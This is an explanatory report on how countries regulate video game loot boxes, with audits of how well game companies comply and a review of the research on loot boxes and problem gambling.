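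Nintendo's racing game *Mario Kart Tour* and three other mobile games connected with the company also had their age ratings raised in Europe. Theriault (2026), in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe*, notes that *Mario Kart Tour* had already closed and says its original version had random draws of drivers and karts. A rating can apparently reflect what a game used to offer as well as what it currently sells.

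PEGI treats games sold on disc differently. It rates *EA Sports FC 27*, the latest game in the football series once called *FIFA*, as 16 but still rates *FC 25* as 3, although it lists paid random items for both. *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16* (Kicevski, 2026) compares the two games. PEGI says there is little point in re-rating a yearly disc release because its successor soon replaces it. The old rating would give a parent who buys *FC 25* second-hand the wrong impression of what is in it.

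PEGI cannot apply the play-by-appointment criteria to older games in the same way, because it never asked publishers about pressure to play and has no record of which games use it. It did have records of paid random items from the 2020 disclosure rule. Because of that labelling duty, when PEGI wanted a stronger rule six years later, it already knew which games the new rule should cover.

The system also has gaps. A publisher cannot release a game on the main consoles without a PEGI rating, but Apple's iPhone store uses its own ratings, and Steam, the largest store for PC games, lets publishers decide whether to show PEGI's. The law backs PEGI ratings in Britain and much of the EU. Even there, a rating protects a child only if a shop or parent acts on it. In PEGI's own survey, half of the parents who knew the labels said they always followed them when buying games.

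### Brazil turns a rating into a ban

Brazil's Law 15.211, adopted in September 2025, prohibits loot boxes in games that are aimed at children and adolescents or that minors are likely to play. A game's age rating helps determine whether the ban applies. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their Brazilian revenue, with a limit of R$50 million per violation.

In the separate court case against Activision Blizzard, the judge had to decide whether loot boxes were gambling for minors. Under the new law, the authorities need to show only that a game contains loot boxes and has a young audience. The law has already affected *Pokémon Go*, which Theriault reports has been unable to sell egg incubators in Brazil since June 2026. Players use the incubators to hatch eggs that contain random creatures.

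A company can respond by removing the loot boxes or by trying to keep minors out. In the second case, adults can still buy them, and the protection depends on how well the company checks ages.

### The *Genshin Impact* settlement

General consumer law forbids deceptive or unfair selling of any product, so authorities can use it against loot boxes without a special rule. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with HoYoverse over *Genshin Impact*. The company agreed to pay $20 million and to change how it sells loot boxes to American players. It disputed many of the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

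The government alleged that HoYoverse had misled players about the odds of winning the heroes in its advertisements and about how much they were likely to spend. It also alleged that selling loot boxes to children and teenagers through a confusing series of currencies was unfair, and that the company broke the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

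The settlement requires HoYoverse to do the following:

- get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16;
- let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, as well as with virtual currency;
- disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies;
- delete the personal data of children under 13 unless a parent agrees that it may keep them.

A player who pays in dollars can immediately see that a draw costs more than $2. But the settlement does not require HoYoverse to sell the advertised hero at a fixed price, so the player is still paying for a chance to get it.

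In court, the government would have had a harder task than a rating body. To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their purchase. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The privacy allegation, which required no such weighing, was also the legal basis for the $20 million penalty, since the FTC can seek civil penalties for breaches of the children's privacy rule but generally not for a first act of deception. The settlement binds only HoYoverse, though other publishers may take its terms as a warning.

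### Real prices for virtual money in the EU

In March 2025 the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, through which the consumer authorities of EU countries act together, published seven principles on virtual currency. The principles interpret what three existing directives, on unfair commercial practices, consumer rights and unfair contract terms, require of the whole game industry.

Under the principles, a game should show the price of an item in real money next to its price in gems or coins. It should not hide the cost by using a series of currencies, or make players buy more currency than they need. Players should get clear information before they pay, fair contract terms, and 14 days to change their minds about currency they have not used. Designers should also take account of vulnerable players, especially children.

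*Genshin Impact* would need several changes to comply with the authorities' principles. It would have to label each draw with a price in real money, calculated without bulk discounts, which would be about $2.64 at the American rate for the smallest bundle. It would also have to let players choose how much currency to buy, instead of offering only bundles that leave an awkward amount left over. The principles would not prohibit it from selling random draws.

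The principles themselves are not binding. If a company ignores them, an authority has to prove that it breached the underlying directives, usually by showing that a practice is likely to make an average consumer make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If the practice affects a vulnerable group such as children, the authority can consider an average member of that group instead. Some practices are illegal without such proof, including advertisements that directly urge children to buy. When the network published the principles, it was pursuing the Swedish company behind *Star Stable*, an online horse game with many young players, over advertising of this kind and sales that put children under time pressure.

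Companies can contest the reasoning behind the price labels by arguing that the player makes a purchase when buying the gems, and that spending them later is just part of the game. If a court agreed, the right to a real-money price and a refund might apply only to the gems. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), the Digital Fairness Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2026 would settle the question of prices by requiring games to show what their currency costs in real money.

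### Britain lets the industry write the rules

After deciding in 2022 not to extend its Gambling Act to loot boxes, the British government asked games companies to agree on protections themselves. Officials set up a working group that included EA, Activision Blizzard King, Sony, Nintendo, Apple and Google. On 18 July 2023 the industry's trade body, Ukie, published 11 principles.

The main promise is to use technical controls to stop anyone under 18 from acquiring a paid loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge. The word "or" weakens the promise, because a parent may know about a purchase without having agreed to it. In *Loot boxes in video games*, its response to the principles, the culture department (DCMS) asked for a firmer measure, a default spending limit of £0 on children's accounts.

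Companies also promised to disclose loot boxes before a player buys or downloads a game, give clear odds, and be lenient with refunds when a child spends money without permission. DIGIT, a technology news site, also lists a commitment to tackle the unauthorised sale of loot box items. Tackling these sales protects players from fraud, but it also helps companies keep their loot boxes outside the Gambling Act.

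No regulator enforces these principles, but some of the promises overlap with existing law. For example, the Advertising Standards Authority has ruled that app store listings must disclose loot boxes, so it can rule against a company that hides them.

The government defended this approach in 2023, arguing that voluntary measures were easier to adapt than legislation. It gave the industry 12 months to implement the principles and kept legislation as an option. Research described by the Royal Society (2025) found that most companies did not comply. The government had meanwhile commissioned its own study, which it published with a new plan on 4 December 2026.

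DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) sets out the plan's four points:

- better tools for checking ages;
- greater awareness of the risks;
- clearer information about what players are buying;
- monitoring and reporting obligations.

The government's stated aim is now that no child should get a loot box without a parent's permission, and that the parent should understand the risks. This is a higher standard than "consent or knowledge", and the study suggests it will be hard to meet. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) reports that about a third of the 2,331 parents surveyed had never heard of loot boxes or the currency used to buy them. Such a parent might approve a purchase of "500 gems" without realising that the gems will pay for random draws.

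The government's most prominent figure, that 45% of children have spent money on loot boxes, is less reliable. According to Indie Tooling, it comes from a survey of 2,493 pupils aged 11 to 17 and includes those who had bought virtual currency, so a girl who bought coins to pay for a particular hat would count. The researchers used whichever schools they could reach, so the pupils may not be typical of the country. The figure is more than double the 21.4% found among 11- to 16-year-olds in Northern Ireland, and the broader question may account for part of the difference.

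Ukie has agreed to lead the work and will write a detailed action plan with the government. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow. The government's press release gives no deadline, and EconoTimes' *UK Presses Game Industry to Tighten Loot-Box Safeguards for Children* (2026) notes that it also names no penalties or independent enforcer. For now, a company that doesn't publish its odds in Britain breaks a promise made by its trade body, whereas in South Korea it can receive an order backed by criminal penalties.

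## Did game companies obey the rules, and how did they get round them?

Compliance has ranged from almost complete to zero, depending on the rule and the country. Researchers usually measure it by playing the highest-earning games and checking whether each one contains a forbidden loot box or lacks the required odds or warning. Companies have complied best where a law required them to publish information, and worst where a rule threatened their sales or nobody enforced it.

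### Belgium, four years after the ban

Xiao tested Belgium's ban in mid-2022 for *Breaking Ban*, which came out in January 2023. He published his predictions and method before collecting any data so that he could not adjust them later to suit the results.

Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. His protocol required him to travel there, set his phone to the Belgian App Store and play each game for up to an hour. He could not rely on online videos, because they might show another country's version. When he found a paid loot box, he took screenshots of the purchase page and Apple's payment request. He did not complete the purchase because Belgian law forbids knowingly taking part in unlicensed gambling, so paying could have been a crime.

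If no loot box appeared within the hour, the game counted as having none. This method could have missed a few, but in an earlier British study of 77 games with loot boxes, researchers identified 73 by playing them and needed online searches for only four.

Three of Xiao's predictions failed:

- He predicted that none of the 100 games would sell loot boxes, and allowed for up to two errors. He found 82.
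- He predicted the same for games that Apple rated as suitable for children, which could not lawfully have sold gambling even with a licence. Among games rated 12+ or lower, 80.2% sold loot boxes.
- He predicted a lower rate than in Western countries without a ban, which he put at 65%. The Belgian rate was significantly higher.

Xiao based the 65% in the third result on surveys that had found rates of 59% in Britain and 62% in Australia in 2019, and 77% in Britain in 2021. He chose a figure near the low end to avoid exaggerating any benefit of the ban. By 2024 the British rate was between 81% and 83%, according to *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*. Belgium's rate was therefore close to that of Britain, which had no ban, so the third result does not mean that the ban increased the number of loot boxes. The 18 Belgian games without loot boxes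 do not show that 18 companies obeyed, because a similar share of British games have none.

Some of the study's classifications are open to dispute. Karhulahti (2022), who oversaw its peer review, published the reviews in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*. He questioned the entry for *Wild Rift*, a battle game in which players could buy a season pass, play to earn rewards, exchange these for "energy" and use the energy to open loot boxes. Karhulahti doubted whether selling the pass counts as selling the loot box, and warned that other interpretations could make the true rate significantly lower than 82%. But dozens of games would have to change category before the ban looked effective.

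### Getting past a block

Xiao's fourth prediction, that players could easily get round the ban, was correct. He planned to take a phone to Belgium with the British versions of *Hearthstone*, *Genshin Impact* and the Finnish game *Brawl Stars* already installed. Karhulahti reports that he could reach British loot boxes from Belgium.

Two games in the sample tried to block players in Belgium by checking their internet addresses. *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* (Xiao and Denoo, 2023) names them as *Governor of Poker 3* and *Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle*. Players could get past both checks with a virtual private network (VPN), a common service that makes a phone appear to be in another country. For a time, the block on *Governor of Poker 3* failed at Brussels Airport even without a VPN.

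One reviewer pointed out that this shows players can get round the restrictions, but not how many do. Denoo, Dupont and colleagues (2023) asked Belgian adolescents aged 11 to 18 about this in *Counterplay*. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 13.3% of Dutch-speaking Belgian teenagers who opened paid loot boxes admitted getting round restrictions. The others may not have needed to, because most popular games still sold loot boxes openly.

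### Odds that are hard to find

More companies have published their odds than have given up loot boxes, which costs far more. *What are the odds?* examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on 21 June 2021 and found loot boxes in 77. At the time, the only rule on odds came from the industry itself. The researchers set aside *Roblox* and *Minecraft*, where users create and sell the content, and found odds in 64.0% of the remaining 75. In China, where the law required disclosure, the rate had been 95.6%.

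In March and April 2024, Xiao and Park (2025, *Better than industry self-regulation*) examined the 100 iPhone games that were highest-grossing in South Korea on 22 March, the day the country's disclosure law took effect. They found loot boxes in 90 games and disclosed odds in 76 of those, a compliance rate of 84.4%. Because they checked so soon after the law took effect, some of the companies behind the other 14 games may have complied a few months later.

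Several Korean games disclosed their probabilities in ways that gave players little help. The purchase page of the baseball game *MaguMagu 2024* directed players to "Options > Account > Probability information". To get there, a player had to close the page, return to the home screen and open a menu hidden behind a gear icon. *Mafia42* only referred players to its "official cafe", an online forum that requires an identity check for full access. Xiao and Park counted both games as compliant because the official guidance allows written directions in some circumstances, but they saw no reason why either game could not have included a link.

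Other games failed the test even though their companies had apparently tried to comply. In *EA Sports FC Mobile*, the button for the odds led to an error page. *Com2uS Pro Baseball 2024* linked to a long list of loot box odds that left out the box on sale. *Brawl Stars* published its odds only on a support website, in English, with no link from the Korean game.

Xiao and Park checked only the first loot box they found in each game, so they probably overstated compliance. Closer checks in Britain and China had found games that disclosed the odds for their main loot boxes but not for minor ones. The researchers also left out paid upgrades and combinations of items, which the Korean law covers but take longer to understand.

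This kind of audit would also have missed Nexon's false odds for *MapleStory*, because it checks only whether a company publishes odds. The Korea Fair Trade Commission used internal company documents to establish that the odds were false, and it fined Nexon many years after the events.

### Britain's voluntary principles

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Assessing compliance with UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of the promises that the British games industry had made in 2023. They examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before the deadline of 18 July 2024, and repeated the exercise afterwards to see whether companies had improved. In games with loot boxes:

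- none asked for a parent's explicit consent before letting under-18s buy them;
- 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes, always somewhere hard to notice;
- 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box that the researchers found.

Every game that broke the rules before the deadline still broke them months later, even though Xiao and Lund had sent their evidence to Ukie and Apple and asked them to remove games whose companies did nothing.

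The share of games found to comply fell from 64.0% in 2021 to 8.6% in 2024, but the two studies used different tests. The earlier study counted a game as compliant if it disclosed odds for at least one loot box, while Xiao and Lund required odds for all of them. The stricter test alone can cause a drop this large, so the figures do not show that companies became more secretive.

Parental controls don't meet the commitment in the principles to stop every child from buying without a parent's consent or knowledge, because they protect only the children of parents who use them. Ukie could still cite these controls to object to the zero for parental consent, since a parent who has turned on purchase approval will see a request even if the game has no consent check of its own. Ukie's chief executive says that parental controls and spending limits already help parents, and the study that DCMS commissioned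 found these tools widely available and parents generally aware of them.

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Country and year | Rule | Games tested | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Publish odds (law) | Games with loot boxes | 95.6% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Publish odds (law) | 90 with loot boxes | 84.4% |
| Britain, 2021 | Publish odds (industry rule) | 75 with loot boxes | 64.0% |
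| Britain, 2024 | Publish odds for every loot box (industry rule) | Games with loot boxes | 8.6% |
| Britain, 2024 | Get a parent's consent (industry rule) | Games with loot boxes | 0% |
| Belgium, 2022 | No paid loot boxes (criminal law) | All top 100 games | At most 18% |

Legal force isn't enough to make game companies comply, since they broke Belgium's rule even though it carried the heaviest penalties of all. That rule also demanded the most of them, because many mobile games earn most of their money from loot boxes.

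### Missing labels and illegal adverts

Google's app store can show a label warning that a game sells random items. In South Korea, Xiao and Park found no label on 31 of the 90 games in which they saw loot boxes. The country's rating body checked these games, agreed that at least 30 needed the label, and promised to seek corrections. Three other games carried the label although the researchers found no loot box in an hour of play, so their method probably missed some loot boxes.

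Missing labels can weaken later rules. PEGI relied on its disclosure records when it raised the ratings of older games, and those records may omit games whose publishers never declared their loot boxes.

Compliance in advertising has also been poor. Britain's advertising rules require adverts for a game to disclose its loot boxes, but the BBC's *Top-selling mobile games break rules on loot boxes* reported that only two of the 45 highest-grossing games on Google's store did so. *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium* (Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar British figure of 7% from an audit of social media.

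In Belgium, advertising illegal gambling is a separate crime, with fines of up to €576,000. EU law requires Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to keep a public archive of adverts, which Xiao and his colleagues searched for 372 games with loot boxes or simulated casino games. They used the Netherlands, which has no such ban, for comparison. If a company advertised a game there but not in Belgium, it might be obeying Belgian law. Of the 174 games with Dutch adverts, only four had no Belgian ones. Adverts for one of these, *Dragonheir: Silent Gods*, had targeted the whole world except Belgium and Slovakia, which is unlikely to have been an accident.

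The researchers examined 1,574 Belgian adverts with a combined reach of more than 4.5 million. An account that saw five of the adverts counts five times in that total. One advert for a Harry Potter puzzle game accounts for almost 400,000. The researchers estimate that people under 21, who are not allowed to gamble online in Belgium, account for about 544,000 of the total. Meta reports a single figure for ages 18 to 24, so the researchers assumed that three-sevenths of it belonged to those aged 18 to 20.

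The study reports no court ruling on whether all these adverts were illegal. Xiao and his colleagues argue that an advert for a game that depends on loot boxes promotes the loot boxes, even if it shows only the story. They did not analyse what the adverts showed, and they call them "suspected" illegal advertising.

### Breaking the rule, or designing around it

Some companies broke the rules, while others changed their games so that the rules no longer applied. These changes are lawful and often what the regulator wanted, but they can preserve much of what the rules were meant to stop.

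One publisher removed loot boxes from its game in Belgium, where any paid loot box is illegal. It kept them in the Dutch version but stopped players from selling the prizes, because the Dutch regulator then objected only to prizes that could be sold. Both versions followed the local regulator's reading of the law, but Dutch players could still spend as much as before on random prizes.

Another redesign shows players the next item before they pay. Valve has offered this to French players of *Counter-Strike* since 2019 through an "X-ray scanner". Players can decline the item, but they must buy it before they can look into another case. They therefore know what they are buying each time, but may still buy an item they dislike to see the next one.

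Showing players the next item before they pay need not make a rare item any cheaper. If the wanted item appears 1% of the time, a player who keeps going until it turns up will still buy 100 items on average, as with an ordinary loot box, because they must buy each unwanted item to see the next. But they can stop before paying for something worthless. A court's ruling under gambling law may depend on whether it looks at a single payment, which involves no chance, or the whole series, which does.

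Companies can also stop selling random items. In December 2019 Psyonix, the maker of the car-football game *Rocket League*, replaced its paid crates with "blueprints" that show the item and its price. Others stop selling loot boxes in a particular country or don't release the game there. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among companies that stopped selling them in Belgium. Activision Blizzard never released its fantasy game *Diablo Immortal* in Belgium, and PCGamesN reports that the company kept it out of the Netherlands too.

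| What the company does | Example | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling banned loot boxes | Most top games in Belgium | No, on the regulator's reading |
| Publishes false odds | Nexon in South Korea | No |
| Puts the odds where few will look | *Mafia42* in South Korea | Depends on how exactly the rule fixes the place |
| Sells a pass that leads to loot boxes | *Wild Rift* in Belgium | Disputed |
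| Shows each item before payment | *Counter-Strike* in France | Depends on the definition of gambling |
| Blocks resale of prizes | Dutch version of one game | Yes, where only prizes with a cash value count |
| Sells items at a fixed price | *Rocket League* | Yes |
| Withdraws the loot boxes or the game | EA's *FIFA*, *Diablo Immortal* | Yes |

A precise rule about placement would have prohibited some of the hard-to-find odds disclosures. South Korea's rules are fairly precise: they require companies to list each item separately and to make web pages searchable. But the accompanying guidance allows a company to give written directions to the odds when the game's design leaves no better option, and *MaguMagu 2024* used that exception without any obvious need.

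### Who checked, and who punished

Belgium's justice minister accepted Xiao's findings in August 2022. According to Xiao and Denoo, the minister explained that the gambling regulator lacked money and that Apple's store alone held more than a million games. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Xiao needed at most 100 hours of play to check the 100 games that mattered most, less than three weeks' work for one person. But prosecuting dozens of foreign companies would cost far more, and the regulator had no cheaper penalty to use first.

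South Korean officials monitor games and follow up players' complaints, and they have fined several companies for false or misleading odds. Before the 2024 law, an industry body there published a monthly list of games that did not disclose their odds. Valve's *Dota 2* stayed on the list for more than five years. The body reported compliance above 90% throughout, and mostly blamed foreign companies for the non-compliance.

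The new law's maximum fine is about $14,500, which Xiao and Park consider negligible for games that can earn billions of dollars. The Fair Trade Commission's fine against Nexon, under consumer law, was 580 times as large. The threat of prison may be a stronger deterrent, though it is hard to use against managers who live abroad.

In Britain the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has dealt with companies one at a time. It ruled against the racing-game maker Hutch Games for not mentioning paid loot boxes in its store listings. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hutch Games slapped for loot box disclosure violations*, Hutch argued that it did not have to disclose them because players could progress without spending money. The ASA disagreed. In a later case it found that Hutch had put its mention of random purchases deep in a long description, where few people would see it.

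In February 2026 CAP, the ASA's sister body that writes the advertising rules, warned the whole industry in an *Enforcement Notice* covering mobile games on the Apple and Google stores. The notice suggests displaying a statement such as "Contains loot boxes" prominently, where customers can see it without expanding a section or scrolling through several paragraphs. The stores' standard label, "Offers In-App Purchases", is not enough. Companies had until 26 May to comply, when monitoring began.

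The ASA's software scanned nearly 60 million adverts in 2025, and this and its other work led companies to change or remove 22,383 adverts, according to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*. There was less activity on loot boxes in the first months after the deadline than the notice might have suggested. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights June 2026* (2026) describes a ruling against a retailer whose Christmas catalogue advertised a game without mentioning its loot boxes, and predicts more such rulings. But the recent game cases that the ASA discussed that November in Mobilegamer.biz's *Fake mobile game ads* (2026) concerned adverts showing gameplay that the games did not contain.

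If a company keeps running a banned advert, the ASA can ask platforms to act against the company's account and, as a last step, refer the company to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. EU consumer authorities have moved from guidance to enforcement. Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog targeting King, Supercell, Mojang* (2026) reports that by October 2026 they had opened coordinated action against 11 companies, including King, Supercell and Ubisoft, over their virtual currencies. The industry's trade bodies objected.

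### Apple, Google and Meta as enforcers

A regulator with little money could put pressure on the app stores instead of pursuing hundreds of developers. Apple and Google decide which games appear in each country, can remove a game in a day, and take a share of most purchases. A foreign developer that might ignore a Belgian official would find it hard to defy the store it uses to reach its customers.

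The Antwerp lawsuit against Apple, *LS v Apple*, could have settled whether a store must do this. In January 2025 the court agreed that paid loot boxes break Belgian gambling law, and cited Xiao's audit. The harder question was whether Apple was responsible for another company's game. EU law generally protects a service that stores other people's content unless it knows that the content is illegal and fails to remove it. Apple could have known from the news that Belgium treats loot boxes as gambling without knowing that this game contained them.

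Apple settled with the player, which ended the referral to the EU court (case C-47/25) before the court answered. The settlement may have compensated the player, but it left other players and regulators without a ruling they could use.

Xiao and his colleagues propose that the Belgian regulator remove the uncertainty by sending Apple, Google and Meta a list of specific games and adverts. The companies could then no longer claim not to know about them, and would risk liability if they did not act promptly. The regulator would still have to compile an accurate list, and a cautious store might remove lawful games. But this would cost much less than separate prosecutions in many countries.

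Britain has been more lenient with the app stores. Next Big Games' *ASA Loot Box Transparency Enforcement Notice* (2026) explains that Apple and Google were informed of the notice, but that enforcement will focus on publishers. Xiao and Lund's experience suggests that informing a store may achieve little, at least when the rules are voluntary and the store risks no penalty.

### Does an unenforced ban make things worse?

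Xiao argues that Belgium's ban did some harm. Parents may believe that loot boxes have disappeared and stop watching for them. Companies that obey the law lose money and can lose their place in the market to companies that ignore it. He concludes that other countries should not copy a blanket ban.

He did not test either effect in his audit. During peer review, Karhulahti asked him to leave such effects out of the study's summary because they did not come from the data, but the published version still includes both. Testing the claim about parents would require a survey of what Belgian parents believe. The claim also depends on those parents knowing about the ban and about loot boxes, and many parents in the British government's survey did not understand loot boxes.

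The claim about rewarding disobedient companies is more plausible, though it also needs evidence on spending. When a publisher withdraws a game, the games below it rise in the sales chart, but its players may not switch to them. One reviewer gave the example of Nintendo, whose fans might play nothing else. Xiao assumed that Belgians went on spending the same amount on games, in which case the money must have gone to other games.

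The 82% figure can also stay high even if the ban helped players. Suppose the ten biggest games with loot boxes leave Belgium and ten smaller games take their places in the top 100. If eight of those sell loot boxes, the total falls only from 82 to 80, even if Belgians spend far less on loot boxes. The audit covered only iPhone games, while several of the best-known withdrawals, including *FIFA* points and *Counter-Strike* cases, were on consoles and computers. Xiao accepts that the ban probably protected players of certain games from well-known companies.

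More companies acted after the study attracted press coverage in August 2022. According to Xiao's page *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, the puzzle game *Empires & Puzzles* blocked purchases in Belgium that month, and *Roblox* began removing users' paid loot boxes there in September. Konami apologised to Belgian players of its football game for selling them loot boxes "erroneously". Publicity may have worked better in Belgium than through South Korea's old monthly list because the companies also faced possible prosecution.

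Karhulahti suggested that the ban might need time to work. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has climbed from 35% to 60%, though the law may not be the cause. But game companies lose revenue by complying, whereas helmets protect the cyclists who wear them. The later study of advertising also gives little sign of gradual improvement. Its data from the winter of 2024–25, more than six years after Belgium's regulator declared loot boxes illegal, show that 172 of the games on the study's list had still advertised to Belgians.

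## Do loot boxes cause harm, and did the rules reduce it?

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more severe gambling problems. Researchers have found this link in many countries, but it does not prove that loot boxes cause the problems. A single survey can reveal a link, but to show cause, researchers have to follow people over time or run experiments. There is also very little evidence on whether any rule has reduced the problems. To judge a rule, researchers have to compare what players do with and without it.

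### How strong is the link with problem gambling?

Many of these surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions about the past year. One asks whether people went back another day to try to win back money they had lost. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Researchers then sort people into four groups, using either the original boundaries or a revised set:

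| Group | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 0 | 0 |
| Low risk | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| Moderate risk | 3–7 | 5–7 |
| Problem gambling | 8 or more | 8 or more |

A score of 4 counts as moderate risk under the original boundaries and low risk under the revised ones. The index is a screening tool, so a high score is not a medical diagnosis.

Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 adult gamers for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*. Differences in the severity of gambling problems accounted for 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4% for other in-game items. This suggests that the random prizes matter, and not just a habit of spending money in games. The article also gave a far larger figure, 37.7%, but Zendle and Cairns withdrew it in *Correction* (2019) because it came from a statistical test they had not used in the published version.

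About 88% of the people in that survey were men, and all had chosen to take part in a study of loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who had not volunteered for a loot box study and did not know the survey's purpose. The result was almost the same, at 5.1%. When Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, the figure was 12%.

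In 2021 Garea and colleagues pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The two measures therefore share just under 7% of their variation (0.26 squared). If both followed a bell curve, about 58% of players with above-average loot box spending would also have above-average gambling problems, compared with 50% if there were no link. This is only a rough guide, because real spending is much more lopsided than a bell curve.

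A modest correlation across all players can coexist with a large difference in problem gambling rates between buyers and non-buyers. Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, surveyed 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 in Britain. *Loot box engagement*, a review, reports that 16.9% of those who had bought loot boxes were problem gamblers, compared with 3.7% of the whole sample. That implies a rate of about 2% among non-buyers, though most buyers were not problem gamblers either.

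Players who regard loot boxes as gambling may count their loot box losses when they answer the index, in which case loot box spending would be partly correlated with itself. Xiao reports that his team told participants to leave loot boxes out of their answers and still found the link. Players also have to remember what they spent, often through several virtual currencies, and this problem is harder to fix. Companies have exact records, but almost all have refused to share them.

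Studies have occasionally failed to find the link. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) did not find it among 879 players in China. Xiao thinks the samples in such studies were probably too small, and a later, larger Chinese survey, *Loot boxes, gambling-related risk factors, and mental health in Mainland China*, did find the link.

### Which comes first?

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), Hibai López González of the University of Barcelona gives three main explanations for the link between loot boxes and gambling. Loot boxes may lead players to gamble, people who already gamble may be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as a taste for risk may draw the same people to both. All three could be true at once for different players.

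To test whether loot box spending comes before gambling or after it, Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed 415 young adults who did not gamble and 221 who did, and again six months later. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the second survey. Spending on fixed-price items did not predict this. There was also some evidence for the opposite direction. Among people who did not use loot boxes at first, those with mistaken beliefs about gambling, such as seeing patterns in chance, later spent more on them.

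The same research group repeated the study in British Columbia with much less data. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) began with 83 non-gamblers. Of the 54 who returned after six months, seven had started gambling. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. The researchers then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines earlier evidence with new data, and found moderate support for the effect. But the earlier evidence was Brooks and Clark's own results, so this is not independent confirmation. Also, 35 of the 83 "non-gamblers" had gambled at some point in their lives, so some of the seven may have been going back to it. The study did find, by standard tests, that people who spent more on loot boxes later spent more on gambling.

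In *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) followed 2,213 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 17. Those who had bought loot boxes were 2.87 times as likely as the others to report online gambling in the first survey, and 2.28 times as likely six months later. The researchers do not appear to have excluded pupils who already gambled, so the later figure may largely reflect the initial difference.

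The Spanish study also found that girls who had bought loot boxes were almost 11 times as likely to show signs of a gambling disorder six months later. This figure deserves little weight because only nine girls showed such signs, and the plausible range ran from about 2 times to 49 times. The study found no statistically significant difference for boys.

In a longer Belgian study, Grosemans and colleagues surveyed adolescents in the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23 (*Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements more likely to start*, publisher's announcement, 2025). Those who used gambling-like features in the first winter were more likely to gamble a year later, but early gambling did not lead to more use of those features. More than 2,000 young people answered each survey, but only 561 answered both. The study also grouped loot boxes with prize wheels, casino-style games and gambling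 videos, so it provides little evidence about loot boxes in particular. It counted even a single use in the past year.

Even though the loot boxes came first, a third trait could explain both the loot box purchases and the later gambling. A boy who enjoys taking chances can buy loot boxes at 13 but cannot legally enter a casino until he is an adult. He would buy loot boxes first and gamble later even if the loot boxes had no effect on him. Brooks and Clark's comparison with fixed-price items shows that a general willingness to spend is not the whole explanation, but someone who enjoys taking chances would prefer loot boxes to fixed-price items anyway.

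The evidence that impulsivity is the third trait is fairly weak, although impulsivity often accompanies gambling. Xiao's review found that its link with loot box spending was mostly very weak, and Wardle and Zendle's result held after they adjusted for it. Sensation seeking is more consistently linked with loot box spending. Family may matter too, since the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation in Australia lists having parents who gamble as a risk factor. The foundation also found that teenagers who played simulated gambling games were more likely to gamble as young adults, but that daily gamers were not necessarily more likely to. An Irish study, *Kid gamers to adult gamblers?*, did find that online gaming at 17 was linked with more frequent online gambling at 20, but it found no such link for computer gaming at nine.

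Another approach is to ask people whether one activity led them to the other. In a study that Xiao describes, about 20% of those who had taken up loot boxes or gambling said that the first had contributed to their starting the second. Some described moving from loot boxes to gambling, and others the reverse. People sometimes misjudge why they did something, but these answers fit the idea that each activity can lead to the other.

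A randomised experiment would be far more convincing. A game company could remove loot boxes for a random half of its adult players and later ask both halves about gambling, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The surveys make it plausible that loot boxes lead some young people to gamble, but they do not show how many, or whether those people come to harm, since someone who starts gambling by buying a lottery ticket may never have a problem with it.

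### Losing money is also a harm

Loot boxes can harm players financially even if they never take up gambling. Xiao mentions a girl in Singapore who charged her father's card 89 times and spent about SG$20,000 on *Genshin Impact*. At least in individual cases, it is much easier to show that loot boxes caused this kind of harm than that they led a player to gamble.

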